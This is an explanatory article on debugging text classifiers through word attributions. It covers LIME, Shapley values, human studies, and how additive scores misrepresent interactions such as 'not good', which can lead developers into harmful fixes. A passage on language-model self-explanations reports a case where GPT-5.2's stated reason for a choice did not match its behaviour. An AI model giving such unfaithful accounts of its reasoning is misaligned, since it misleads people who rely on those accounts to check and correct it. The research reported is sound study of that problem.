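# Debugging text models through their explanations, and whether misleading word attributions lead people to make them worse

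## What it means to debug a text model through its explanations

In explanation-based debugging, people look at an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction and say what is wrong with it, and a developer or a program then changes the model accordingly. Most of the models in this line of work sort text, such as by filing email into folders, catching spam, or deciding whether a review is favourable. The method is appealing because someone who notices that a spam filter is reacting to the wrong word ought to be able to correct it. But the most common kind of explanation, a score for each word, simplifies what the model does, so a repair based on it can go wrong.

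### A classifier with a bug

A text classifier is a function that takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list. A developer collects example texts with their correct labels (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The developer hopes the function will then also correctly label texts outside the training data.

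In an invented example, a hobby forum wants a classifier to sort new posts into "gardening" and "cooking", and trains it on 1,000 old posts, 500 of each. One gardener, who signs as Marlowe, wrote 120 of the gardening posts and one of the cooking posts. Because the name predicts the correct label in 120 of those 121 posts, the algorithm gives it a lot of weight. The accuracy looks fine when the developer tests the classifier on other posts from the same months, because Marlowe wrote some of those too. Later, Marlowe takes up baking, and the classifier starts labeling Marlowe's posts about bread as gardening.

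The link between the name and the topic is a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it. It is also a bug in a wider sense than programmers usually mean, since the code may be correct. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination anywhere in the learning or prediction process that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. The contamination can be in the training data, as with Marlowe, in the parameters, for example when a coding error resets some of them, or in the texts the model receives in use.

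In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection popular with researchers that contains about 18,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups. The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, partly by using words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group. When the headers were removed, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead.

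*The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how much a classifier can rely on such clues. A simple classifier for four of the groups had an F-score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.88. Removing headers, signatures and quoted replies from the test posts lowered the score to 0.77. Retraining the classifier on posts without that material left the score at 0.77, so removing bad clues does not by itself give a classifier better ones.

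### Explaining, giving feedback, updating

The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the repair as a loop of three steps, which would go as follows on the forum.

The developer first asks for an explanation of a mistake. The post reads "My starter has doubled overnight", with Marlowe's name underneath, and the classifier gives it a 0.71 probability of being about gardening. The explanation starts at 0.50, the output before any words are considered, then adds 0.34 for "Marlowe", −0.08 for "starter", −0.05 for "doubled" and 0 for every other word, for a total of 0.71.

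Next comes the feedback. The developer reads the list, sees that a signature is outweighing the bread, and responds with a correction: ignore "Marlowe".

The last step is to update the model. The developer could delete the name from all the training posts and retrain the classifier, roughly as Ribeiro and colleagues did with words that crowd workers had picked out of newsgroup posts. Other methods change the model's parameters directly, or alter the training procedure so that the new model follows the feedback.

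The loop can run several times, starting with the worst faults. But a series of fixes can make the model worse overall, even if each fix is sensible for the prediction that prompted it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni take this warning from earlier work on "local decision pitfalls".

### What the scores are

A score such as the +0.34 for "Marlowe" is an attribution, a number that represents how much one word or other input feature contributed to a prediction. The list above is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by listing the ten words with the largest weights for each label. Scikit-learn's list for the atheism group includes "keith" and "livesey" as well as "atheists". Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. "Marlowe" decides the label of posts that contain the name but doesn't affect the rest, and Ribeiro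 and colleagues warn that a feature can matter near one text without mattering to the model overall.

The forum explanation is also additive. It treats the prediction as a sum of separate contributions, one for each word. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is the starting value, φ₁ is the attribution of the first word, and z₁ is 1 if that word is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on for all n words. If the developer sets the z for "Marlowe" to 0, the sum falls from 0.71 to 0.37, which implies that the classifier would label the post as cooking without the signature. But g only approximates the classifier, and may not match it when a word is removed. For example, g has no term for an interaction, which is the difference between two words' joint effect and the sum of their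 separate effects.

Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods shared this form. One was Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME, which deletes words from a text at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a formula of this kind to the results.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation's faithfulness must be kept separate from its plausibility. The stand-in is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Suppose that Marlowe posts about compost and seedlings, but the classifier uses only the name. A display that highlighted "compost" and "seedlings" would look sensible but be false. The developer needs the display that highlights "Marlowe", even though it looks silly.

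A silly-looking score may mean that the model has a bug or that the explanation is wrong, and the display looks the same in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell which by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input, not whether it is perfectly faithful. They note that heat maps over words rely on the parts of a text contributing independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

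### Who gives the feedback, and why not just label more data

On the forum, the developer spotted the problem, but somebody else is often better placed to do so. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a classifier for medical records, whose developers would have to ask doctors which words matter. After release, end users can give corrections too. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to sort messages from her colleague Bob. Messages that mention hockey should go to the sports folder, those about their current project to the project folder, and the rest to a separate folder for Bob.

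Alice could drag each message to the right folder, which would give the algorithm more labelled data. But a label gives the algorithm the right answer without the reason for it. After she moves a hockey message from Bob into the sports folder, the algorithm may give weight to Bob's name instead of to hockey. Enough further examples would correct this, but the hockey season may be over before she has them. If the program shows her the words it uses, she can remove "Bob" and add "hockey" immediately. Active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that a person should label next, makes labelling more efficient. But *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that it still doesn't show the person what the model has learned.

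Richer feedback takes longer to give and can go wrong in more ways. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite a 2007 experiment in which people took twice as long to label a document when they also had to mark the words that justified the label (a rationale). They add that a person who labels a text correctly may still give a bad reason for the label, since giving reasons takes deeper knowledge. Kulesza and colleagues accept that users may make a system's predictions worse, so they want every change to be easy to undo. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it safer on the whole to leave corrections to developers and domain experts, partly because a buggy model's explanations can make users lose trust in it.

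Researchers are still working out how end users react. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) includes an experiment with a classifier that sorts passages from computer science and history textbooks and highlights the top words behind each decision. The experiment compares people who give no feedback, people who correct the decision and people who correct the explanation.

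### Fifteen studies, and what has changed since

The 2021 survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni is the best overview of the early evidence. They started from a few well-known papers, followed their citations, and checked 234 further papers from a systematic search. They found only 15 studies that used explanations to expose bugs in language-processing models and human feedback to fix them. All 15 used English data, 13 included text classification, and five used 20 Newsgroups. Ten showed people only local explanations, two only global ones, and three both.

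Of the 15 studies, five used naive Bayes and four used logistic regression, two simple methods that add up a separate contribution for each feature (on a logarithmic scale). When the features are words, an additive explanation can describe such a model exactly, so these studies are poorly suited to detecting harm from explanations that ignore interactions. Only two used pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are neural networks that learn from a large body of general text before a developer adapts them to a task. They represent each word according to the words around it, which a list of separate scores has trouble showing.

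A second limitation is that four of the studies used a program instead of people to supply the corrections. This can show whether an update method works when the feedback is good, but not what people do after misreading an explanation. The survey also repeats a complaint that many of the bugs were too easy, the sort a developer could remove by deleting punctuation or names before training.

Developers can now skip task-specific training and prompt a large language model for a label. The older approach survives because it is cheap. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared the large models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, with BERT-type classifiers on four standard datasets. The BERT-type models did about as well and often better, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay. They are also easier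 to debug in the way described here, because their owner has the parameters and training data, which customers who use a large model over the internet usually don't have.

Spurious correlations are still a problem, but people can now get help finding them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal comes with a yes-or-no test that a program can run on any text.

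### From a misleading score to a worse model

An attribution is misleading if a reader draws a false conclusion about the model from it, either because the score is wrong or because the reader takes it to mean more than it does. A correction is harmful if applying it lowers the model's performance on data that played no part in choosing it. Do misleading attributions lead people to make harmful corrections? For that to happen, four things have to be true in turn:

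1. The attribution misleads: the scores, or the obvious reading of them, misdescribe the model.
2. The person forms a false belief about the model as a result.
3. Because of that belief, the person gives a wrong correction.
4. The updated model does worse on new data.

Suppose the forum's newer classifier has learned to count "starter" towards gardening when "seed" is nearby and towards cooking when "flour" is. For a post about seed starters, an additive explanation gives "starter" a score of +0.20 for gardening but cannot show that the score depends on "seed". The developer concludes that the classifier treats "starter" as a gardening word everywhere, which would be a bug on a forum with many bakers, and has it retrained to ignore the word. The retrained classifier loses a useful clue and misfiles posts that the old one would have classified correctly.

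The chain can break at any point. The developer might distrust the score, or check a few bread posts before making the correction. The correction might also make no difference, because other words carry the same information.

People can draw conclusions that a display does not support. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge image classifiers using attributions. One classifier had learned to rely on image backgrounds, and the attributions correctly showed this. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was not where they expected it, yet some still recommended the model for sale. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 out of 5 for the three attribution methods tested. The study used images, so its result applies only loosely to text, but it is a reason to measure the first two links separately.

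Debugging can also make a model worse when the attributions aren't misleading. The person may be wrong about the subject even though the scores are faithful, or the update method may apply a correct fix badly. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural measure, the difference in test performance before and after debugging. A fall in performance shows that the repair did damage but doesn't identify which step caused it. To test whether the attribution was the cause, an experiment has to change the explanation people see while keeping the model, the task and the update method the same.

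## Choosing an explanation that can reveal the fault

The forum developer found the "Marlowe" bug because the explanation was a list of words and the bug involved a single word. If the fault had been fifty mislabeled posts, the list would probably not have shown it. Someone debugging a model therefore has to think about what sort of fault it might have before choosing a type of explanation.

### How the main kinds work

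Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A logistic regression over words stores one weight for each word. To classify a text, it multiplies each weight by how often the word occurs, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The developer can read the weights directly, and they are a faithful explanation because the model computes its predictions from them. However, the developer has to settle for a simple model.

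LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. After running the classifier f on thousands of copies of a post with random words deleted, it looks for the additive formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the copies z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original post. The program keeps only a few words and gives the rest a score of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any text, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. They warn that if a classifier behaves irregularly even close to the post, there may be no formula of this kind that fits. The developer can ask to see the leftover error, which gives some warning of this.

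Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For a text model, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the post, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. For example, the forum classifier might give "gardening" a probability of 0.50 for an empty post, 0.80 for "Marlowe" alone, 0.40 for "starter" alone and 0.74 for both. "Marlowe" adds 0.30 if it is added first and 0.34 if it is added second, so its value is 0.32. The value for "starter" is −0.08, and 0.50 + 0.32 − 0.08 gives 0.74. A post of n words has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so programs such as Lundberg and Lee's SHAP estimate the averages. Averaging hides how much one word's effect depends on another, which the next section covers.

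Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. This can be close to zero for an important word if the network is already certain of its answer. Integrated gradients gets around the problem by starting from a blank input x̄ and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input x:

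scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Adding up the scores for the numbers that represent a word gives the word's score. The result depends on which input is treated as blank, which researchers disagree about. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients from many slightly noisy copies of the input.

Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples instead of words in the post. They estimate how much the model's error on one text would change if a training example had counted slightly more. The formula is −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train), where each ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on that text with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For Marlowe's bread post, the most influential examples would probably be old gardening posts with the same signature. The estimates are slow to compute and can be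 inaccurate for deep networks.

To summarize a neural network globally, the developer can train a simple "student" model to imitate it and then read the student's weights. This requires a lot of text but no correct labels, since the student learns from the network's predictions. If the student imitates the network poorly, the developer can't learn much about the network from the student's weights. Word clouds for a network's hidden features are another option, better described alongside the repair method that uses them.

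A language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer, either afterward or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The explanation can express conditions that a list of scores cannot, such as that "starter" suggests gardening only in a post about seeds. But it may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Which examples to look at

Because nobody will read a thousand local explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a few, called submodular pick. The program first explains every text in a collection and gives each word an importance, which is the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across the texts. It picks the text whose explanation contains words with the highest total importance, then repeatedly adds the text that contributes the most importance from words not yet covered, until it has as many texts as the person is willing to read.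 This method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that number of texts. On the forum, it would pick one or two of Marlowe's posts, then posts whose explanations cover other words.

They tested the rule with crowd workers, 100 for each combination of explanation method and selection rule. Each worker saw six documents, with six words highlighted in each, and compared two classifiers. The original classifier relied on words such as "Posting", and the cleaned one was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many bad clues. The original did better on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier, even though accuracy on the newsgroup posts favored the original. They did much better when submodular pick selected the documents than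 when the documents were random.

Having both classifiers to compare made this easier than ordinary debugging, where there is usually no cleaned-up version of the model. The rule also gives little importance to words that matter in only a few texts, so it would tend to miss a rare fault.

### Noticing a fault in an image classifier

Several of the best-known tests of whether people notice faults used images. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing explanations, 10 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result is encouraging, but snow is easy to see, and people could already have suspected it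 from the two mistakes.

The 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some people recommended a classifier that relied on image backgrounds, also tested other faults. Participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and an attribution map from one of three methods (gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), then rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. One model worked properly. In the other conditions, the model's last layer was scrambled, it was trained on random labels, it was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, or it was tested on breeds absent from its training data.

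The sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods, and the model with random labels got 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected the scrambled model and the one shown unfamiliar breeds. But their reasons were overwhelmingly that the breed names were wrong, and seldom that the maps looked odd. They hesitated over the background model. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training ones, so its answers presumably looked fine and only the maps could reveal the fault.

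Those participants at least saw maps that highlighted the cause of the fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They used X-rays and dog photographs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

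In tests without people, the attribution maps picked out the tag fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. For the blur, the range was only 0.13 to 0.35. The maps could also suggest a fault in a sound model. On images with a tag, maps for sound models that ignored the tag still resembled the map that a faulty model should produce, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81.

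The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models, after warning one group that there might be spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad maps and influential training images, they tried a concept method called TCAV. Its user collects examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and the program measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to that concept. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend, were:

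| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations moved people from recommending the faulty model to being undecided about it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV can only test a suspicion someone already has, because they have to think of the tag first. People who saw influential examples gave every model a 3, so the examples didn't help them tell good models from bad ones.

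The word "Marlowe" is more like a tag than a blur, so it should be among the easier faults to see. A clue such as the length of a post has no single word to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test on text by Bastings and colleagues, who found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and on the spurious signal.

### Learning to fool a text classifier

Participants in the dog experiments could often see that a prediction was wrong. People may rely more on attributions when they can't judge the prediction themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) uses a task of that kind, in which people try to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They get about 60% right, while a logistic regression gets 87.8% and a BERT classifier 89.8%.

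The study had 173 crowd workers in seven groups of about 25. Each worker did 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each practice review, the worker guessed the model's verdict, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in that verdict. The edits could not change what the review said about the stay, but they could change wording, such as "My husband and I" to "We". Highlighting showed which words mattered according to the group's explanation, and the verdict, confidence and highlighting updated after each edit. A test review followed every two practice reviews and worked the same way, but without highlighting, to measure what the worker had learned.

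Two groups worked with the logistic regression and five with BERT. One BERT group saw no explanation, and the other four saw either LIME, integrated gradients, the weights of a linear student model, or those weights plus a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each class. The student was trained on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 more reviews and matched 88.2% of them. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which workers reversed BERT's prediction.

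| Explanation of BERT | Practice (highlighting visible) | Test (highlighting hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Student's weights | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Student's weights and word lists | 40.6 | 31.6 |

In the test reviews, only the last group clearly beat the group with no explanation. It also cut BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the group with no explanation. The student's weights alone raised the share of reversed verdicts by an estimated 7.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 15.4, so much of the last group's gain may have come from the word lists. Local explanations didn't help once they were removed. One likely reason is that a global weight stays the same from one review to the next, so people can learn it, whereas a LIME score applies only to one review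 and close variants of it.

Someone debugging a model can keep the explanation on the screen, so the practice column may be more relevant. There, integrated gradients did help, but workers shown LIME still did no better than those shown no explanation, even though they followed its highlighting. When they replaced a word, their first choice was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, more than with any other method.

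Workers who could see the logistic regression's exact weights reversed 36.7% of its verdicts in practice, against 8.2% for the group without them, but this advantage nearly disappeared on the test reviews, where the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about either model's verdicts, which were right between 53% and 61% of the time in every group.

Arora and colleagues measured whether people knew which words affected a classifier's predictions. That knowledge helps a person fool the classifier, but correcting it also requires knowing which words shouldn't affect its predictions, and hardly anybody knows that for fake hotel reviews.

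### Different explanations for different faults

The best explanation depends on the question, so LIME can still be useful despite its poor results with BERT. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues also looked for wrongly labelled training photographs. The attribution map for such a photograph was much the same whether the model had learned it with the right label or the wrong one (a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99), so maps would probably not reveal the error. Influence scores did better, and in a trial with 50 mislabelled photographs, the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set.

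Experiments with people are expensive, and most compare only a few explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) suggest testing explanations on a second model first. They train this model on exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and check whether it can learn the right answers. If it can't, the explanation probably doesn't contain the information people would need.

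They checked this against crowd workers, with 20 people for each explanation, on models that classify rows of data instead of text. One task was to say whether increasing a particular feature would raise the model's output. With LIME, the program got 99.7% right and people got 69.4%. With SHAP, the program got 64.9% and people got 41.4%. People given no explanation got 48.6%, but the difference between them and the people given SHAP was not statistically significant. It is easy to assume that a positive Shapley value means increasing the feature would raise the output, but it doesn't.

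The order reversed when the task was to detect a bug in the training data. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38. People correctly judged whether a model had this bug 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with predictions alone. The program's accuracy with SHAP rose from 63.2% when it saw one row at a time to 84% with ten and 100% with a thousand. Its higher accuracy than people's with ten or more rows suggests that an explanation can contain the answer without making it easy for people to find.

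People who don't know the subject may do better with examples than with scores. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on images of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Their 98 participants, all native English speakers, saw 36 predictions, half of them wrong, each with three training images. One group saw the training images that the model treated as most similar to the image being classified. The other group saw typical examples of the predicted digit. The program selected these by using LIME and a global importance measure to locate the regions that mattered for the digit, then picking the training images closest to the digit's average shape in those regions.

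Typical examples made errors easier to notice, since a misread digit doesn't look like them. On a five-point scale of how correct the prediction seemed, people rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average with typical examples and 2.83 with similar ones, while their ratings of right predictions were almost the same with both. With typical examples, they judged 70% of predictions correctly, up from 65% with similar ones, and took 12.9 seconds over each instead of 15.7. Their trust in the system didn't change significantly. The improvement is modest and was measured on clean images of single digits, and people who notice that a prediction is wrong may still not know why.

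### Asking a language model to explain itself

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared word scores with self-explanations from three small language models that answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw one question and the small model's answer, then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. Telling GPT-5-mini which word had the highest attribution score changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Naming the highest-scoring sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points. An explanation that the small model wrote after answering added 2.8 to 4.5 points, and step-by-step reasoning before the answer added 18.4 to 24.0.

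Some of that last gain had little to do with the model being predicted. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama 3's answers, and 18.2 on average when it was predicting those of the other two models. Good reasoning about a passage helps anyone guess what a competent reader would answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a written description, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed from the original in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model.

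The researchers also swapped in explanations from other families' models that had given the same answer, and these were almost as useful. The models' own explanations removed only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the errors, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, and a small part came from information the model had about itself.

Some explanations did harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and between about 6% and 9% for the leading companies' models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped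 the men and the women.

A person would probably have believed that explanation too. In Hong and Roth's earlier *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), self-explanations made human participants better at predicting a model's answers and more confident in their predictions. That confidence is a problem when the explanation is misleading, because a fluent false reason has no odd-looking word to make a developer stop and check.

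## How word scores misstate the effect of words that act together

A list of word scores gives each word one number, so it can't show that "not" reverses "good". Any method that produces such a list has to divide the effect of "not good" between the two words, and different methods divide it differently. An invented model with a two-word vocabulary can show where the numbers come from and how they can mislead a careful reader.

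### Scoring "not good"

The model rates how positive a text is, with 0 for neutral.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "not good" | −2 |

"Good" is praise, "not" has no sentiment of its own, and "not good" is a complaint, so the model handles negation properly.

Two words can be added in only two orders, so each word's Shapley value is the average of two changes in the model's output. Adding "good" first moves the output from 0 to +2, and adding it after "not" moves it from 0 to −2, so its average is 0. Adding "not" first changes nothing, and adding it after "good" moves the output from +2 to −2, so its average is (0 − 4)/2 = −2. The explanation of "not good" is therefore 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", which add up to the model's output.

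Scoring each word by deleting it gives different numbers. Without "good", the output is 0, so "good" gets a score of −2. Without "not", the output is +2, so "not" gets a score of −4. These scores add up to −6, but the output with both words is −2.

The discrepancy comes from the interaction, which for two words is

f(not good) − f(good) − f(not) + f(neither) = −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4

Deleting either word from "not good" removes the whole interaction between them, so the deletion scores count it twice. Shapley values give half of the interaction, −2, to each word, which lowers "good" from +2 to 0 and "not" from 0 to −2. A word whose effects cancel out, like "good" here, gets the same score as a word that the model ignores.

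LIME fits an additive formula to the model's outputs instead. If all four cases count equally, each word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "good" that is 0 − 0 = 0, and for "not" it is −1 − 1 = −2, the same as the Shapley values. (With more than two words, the fit has to weight the cases in a particular way to match them.) The best formula is

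g = 1 + 0 × good − 2 × not

The formula predicts 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the four cases in the table. Every prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The outputs average 0 and their squares add up to 8, so the formula explains half of the variance.

In practice, LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original text. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, "good" scores −0.67 and "not" scores −2.67. The faster the weights fall with each deletion, the closer the scores come to the effects of deleting each word on its own.

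| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Additive fit, equal weights | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Additive fit, weight halves with each deletion | −0.67 | −2.67 | −3.33 |
| Deletion from "not good" | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Every number in the table is correct for the method in its row. The score for "good" still ranges from +2 to −2.

### Two models with the same explanation

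Suppose someone debugging this model sees Shapley values of 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". Because "not" is a function word, like "the" or "of", yet has the entire score, they would naturally suspect that negative reviews in the training data contained more negations and that the model learned to treat "not" as negative in itself. So they tell the model to ignore "not". The output then rises from −2 to +2, rather than to the neutral 0 that the scores imply, and the model now treats "not good" as positive.

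The same correction would have been right for another model.

| Words present | Model that understands negation | Model that dislikes "not" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 |

The model on the right has the suspected bug, and it doesn't react to "good". Its Shapley values for "not good" are also 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". The correction "ignore 'not'" fixes a fault in the model on the right but creates one in the model on the left, and a person can't tell from the explanation which model they have. Running the model on "good" alone would show which it is, since the left model gives +2 and the right model gives 0. Before accepting the correction, a developer can also count how many real predictions deleting "not" fixes or breaks.

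Seeing more explanations might help too. If the person also saw the explanation of "a good film", where "good" scores +2, the different scores would suggest that the word's effect depends on its neighbors. But the rule that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for choosing which texts to show counts each word only once, so it doesn't favor this kind of comparison.

### Wrong scores and misread scores

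A score is wrong if it differs from the number given by its definition. For instance, SHAP's estimates can be poor if it samples too few subsets of words, though more computation usually helps.

A score is misread when it is correct but the reader thinks it measures something else. The −2 for "not" is exactly the word's average effect over the two orders, but the person took it for the effect of deleting the word from this text, which is −4. More computation would not help, because the score is already correct. The person needs a different display or a better grasp of the definition.

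This mistake is easy to make with an additive explanation, because its formula seems to give the model's output for any subset of the words, as when the forum developer added up the scores without "Marlowe".

Wrong scores are hard to catch in text because researchers seldom know what a model used. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes a test that avoids this problem. A language model gets a question and two passages that support different answers. If it gives the second passage's answer, it must have used that passage, so an explanation that scores the first passage's answer highest is wrong. Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of word highlighting on five models and four datasets. Gradient-based scores were poor at indicating which passage a model had used. The position of the relevant passage and the length of the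 text affected all the methods.

### How often features interact

Most of the counts come from tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements instead of a text. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a model trained on the passenger list of the *Titanic*. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. When they added the facts about him in the order sex, class, age, traveling in second class lowered his predicted chance by 7 percentage points. When they added age before class, second class raised it by 48 points. Most second-class passengers were adults, so his class is a bad sign until his age is taken into account. The Shapley value for his class, an average over the possible orders, was +24 points, which doesn't show that the effect is negative in some orders and positive in others.

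To find out how common this is, they trained four models on each of 28 tabular datasets and explained 50 predictions from every model, 5,600 in all. Their method, iBreakDown, calculates the separate effect of each feature and the interaction of each pair, and ranks them by size. It reports a pair only if the interaction is larger than either member's separate effect. For "not good", the interaction of −4 is larger in size than the separate effects of +2 and 0, so iBreakDown would show the phrase as a unit with a contribution of −2.

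| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one feature per tree | 15% |
| Boosted trees, up to two features per tree | 33% |
| Boosted trees, up to three features per tree | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

Gosiewska and Biecek put the overall share at about 71%, but their counts for each dataset add up to 2,036 of the 5,600 explanations, or 36%. Even 36% is probably too high. Boosted trees that use one feature each are additive by construction, so the 15% in the first row are false alarms. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations between features, which may also have produced some of the interactions in the other rows. The share still rises as models become able to combine features, which we would expect if many of the interactions are real.

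In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) directly measured errors in the scores from five explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of parts, some of which combined several features. Because they knew the formulas, they knew what each part contributed to each output. They also trained models with this structure on three tabular datasets (house prices, criminal records and credit applications) and on images of handwritten digits. None of the tests used text.

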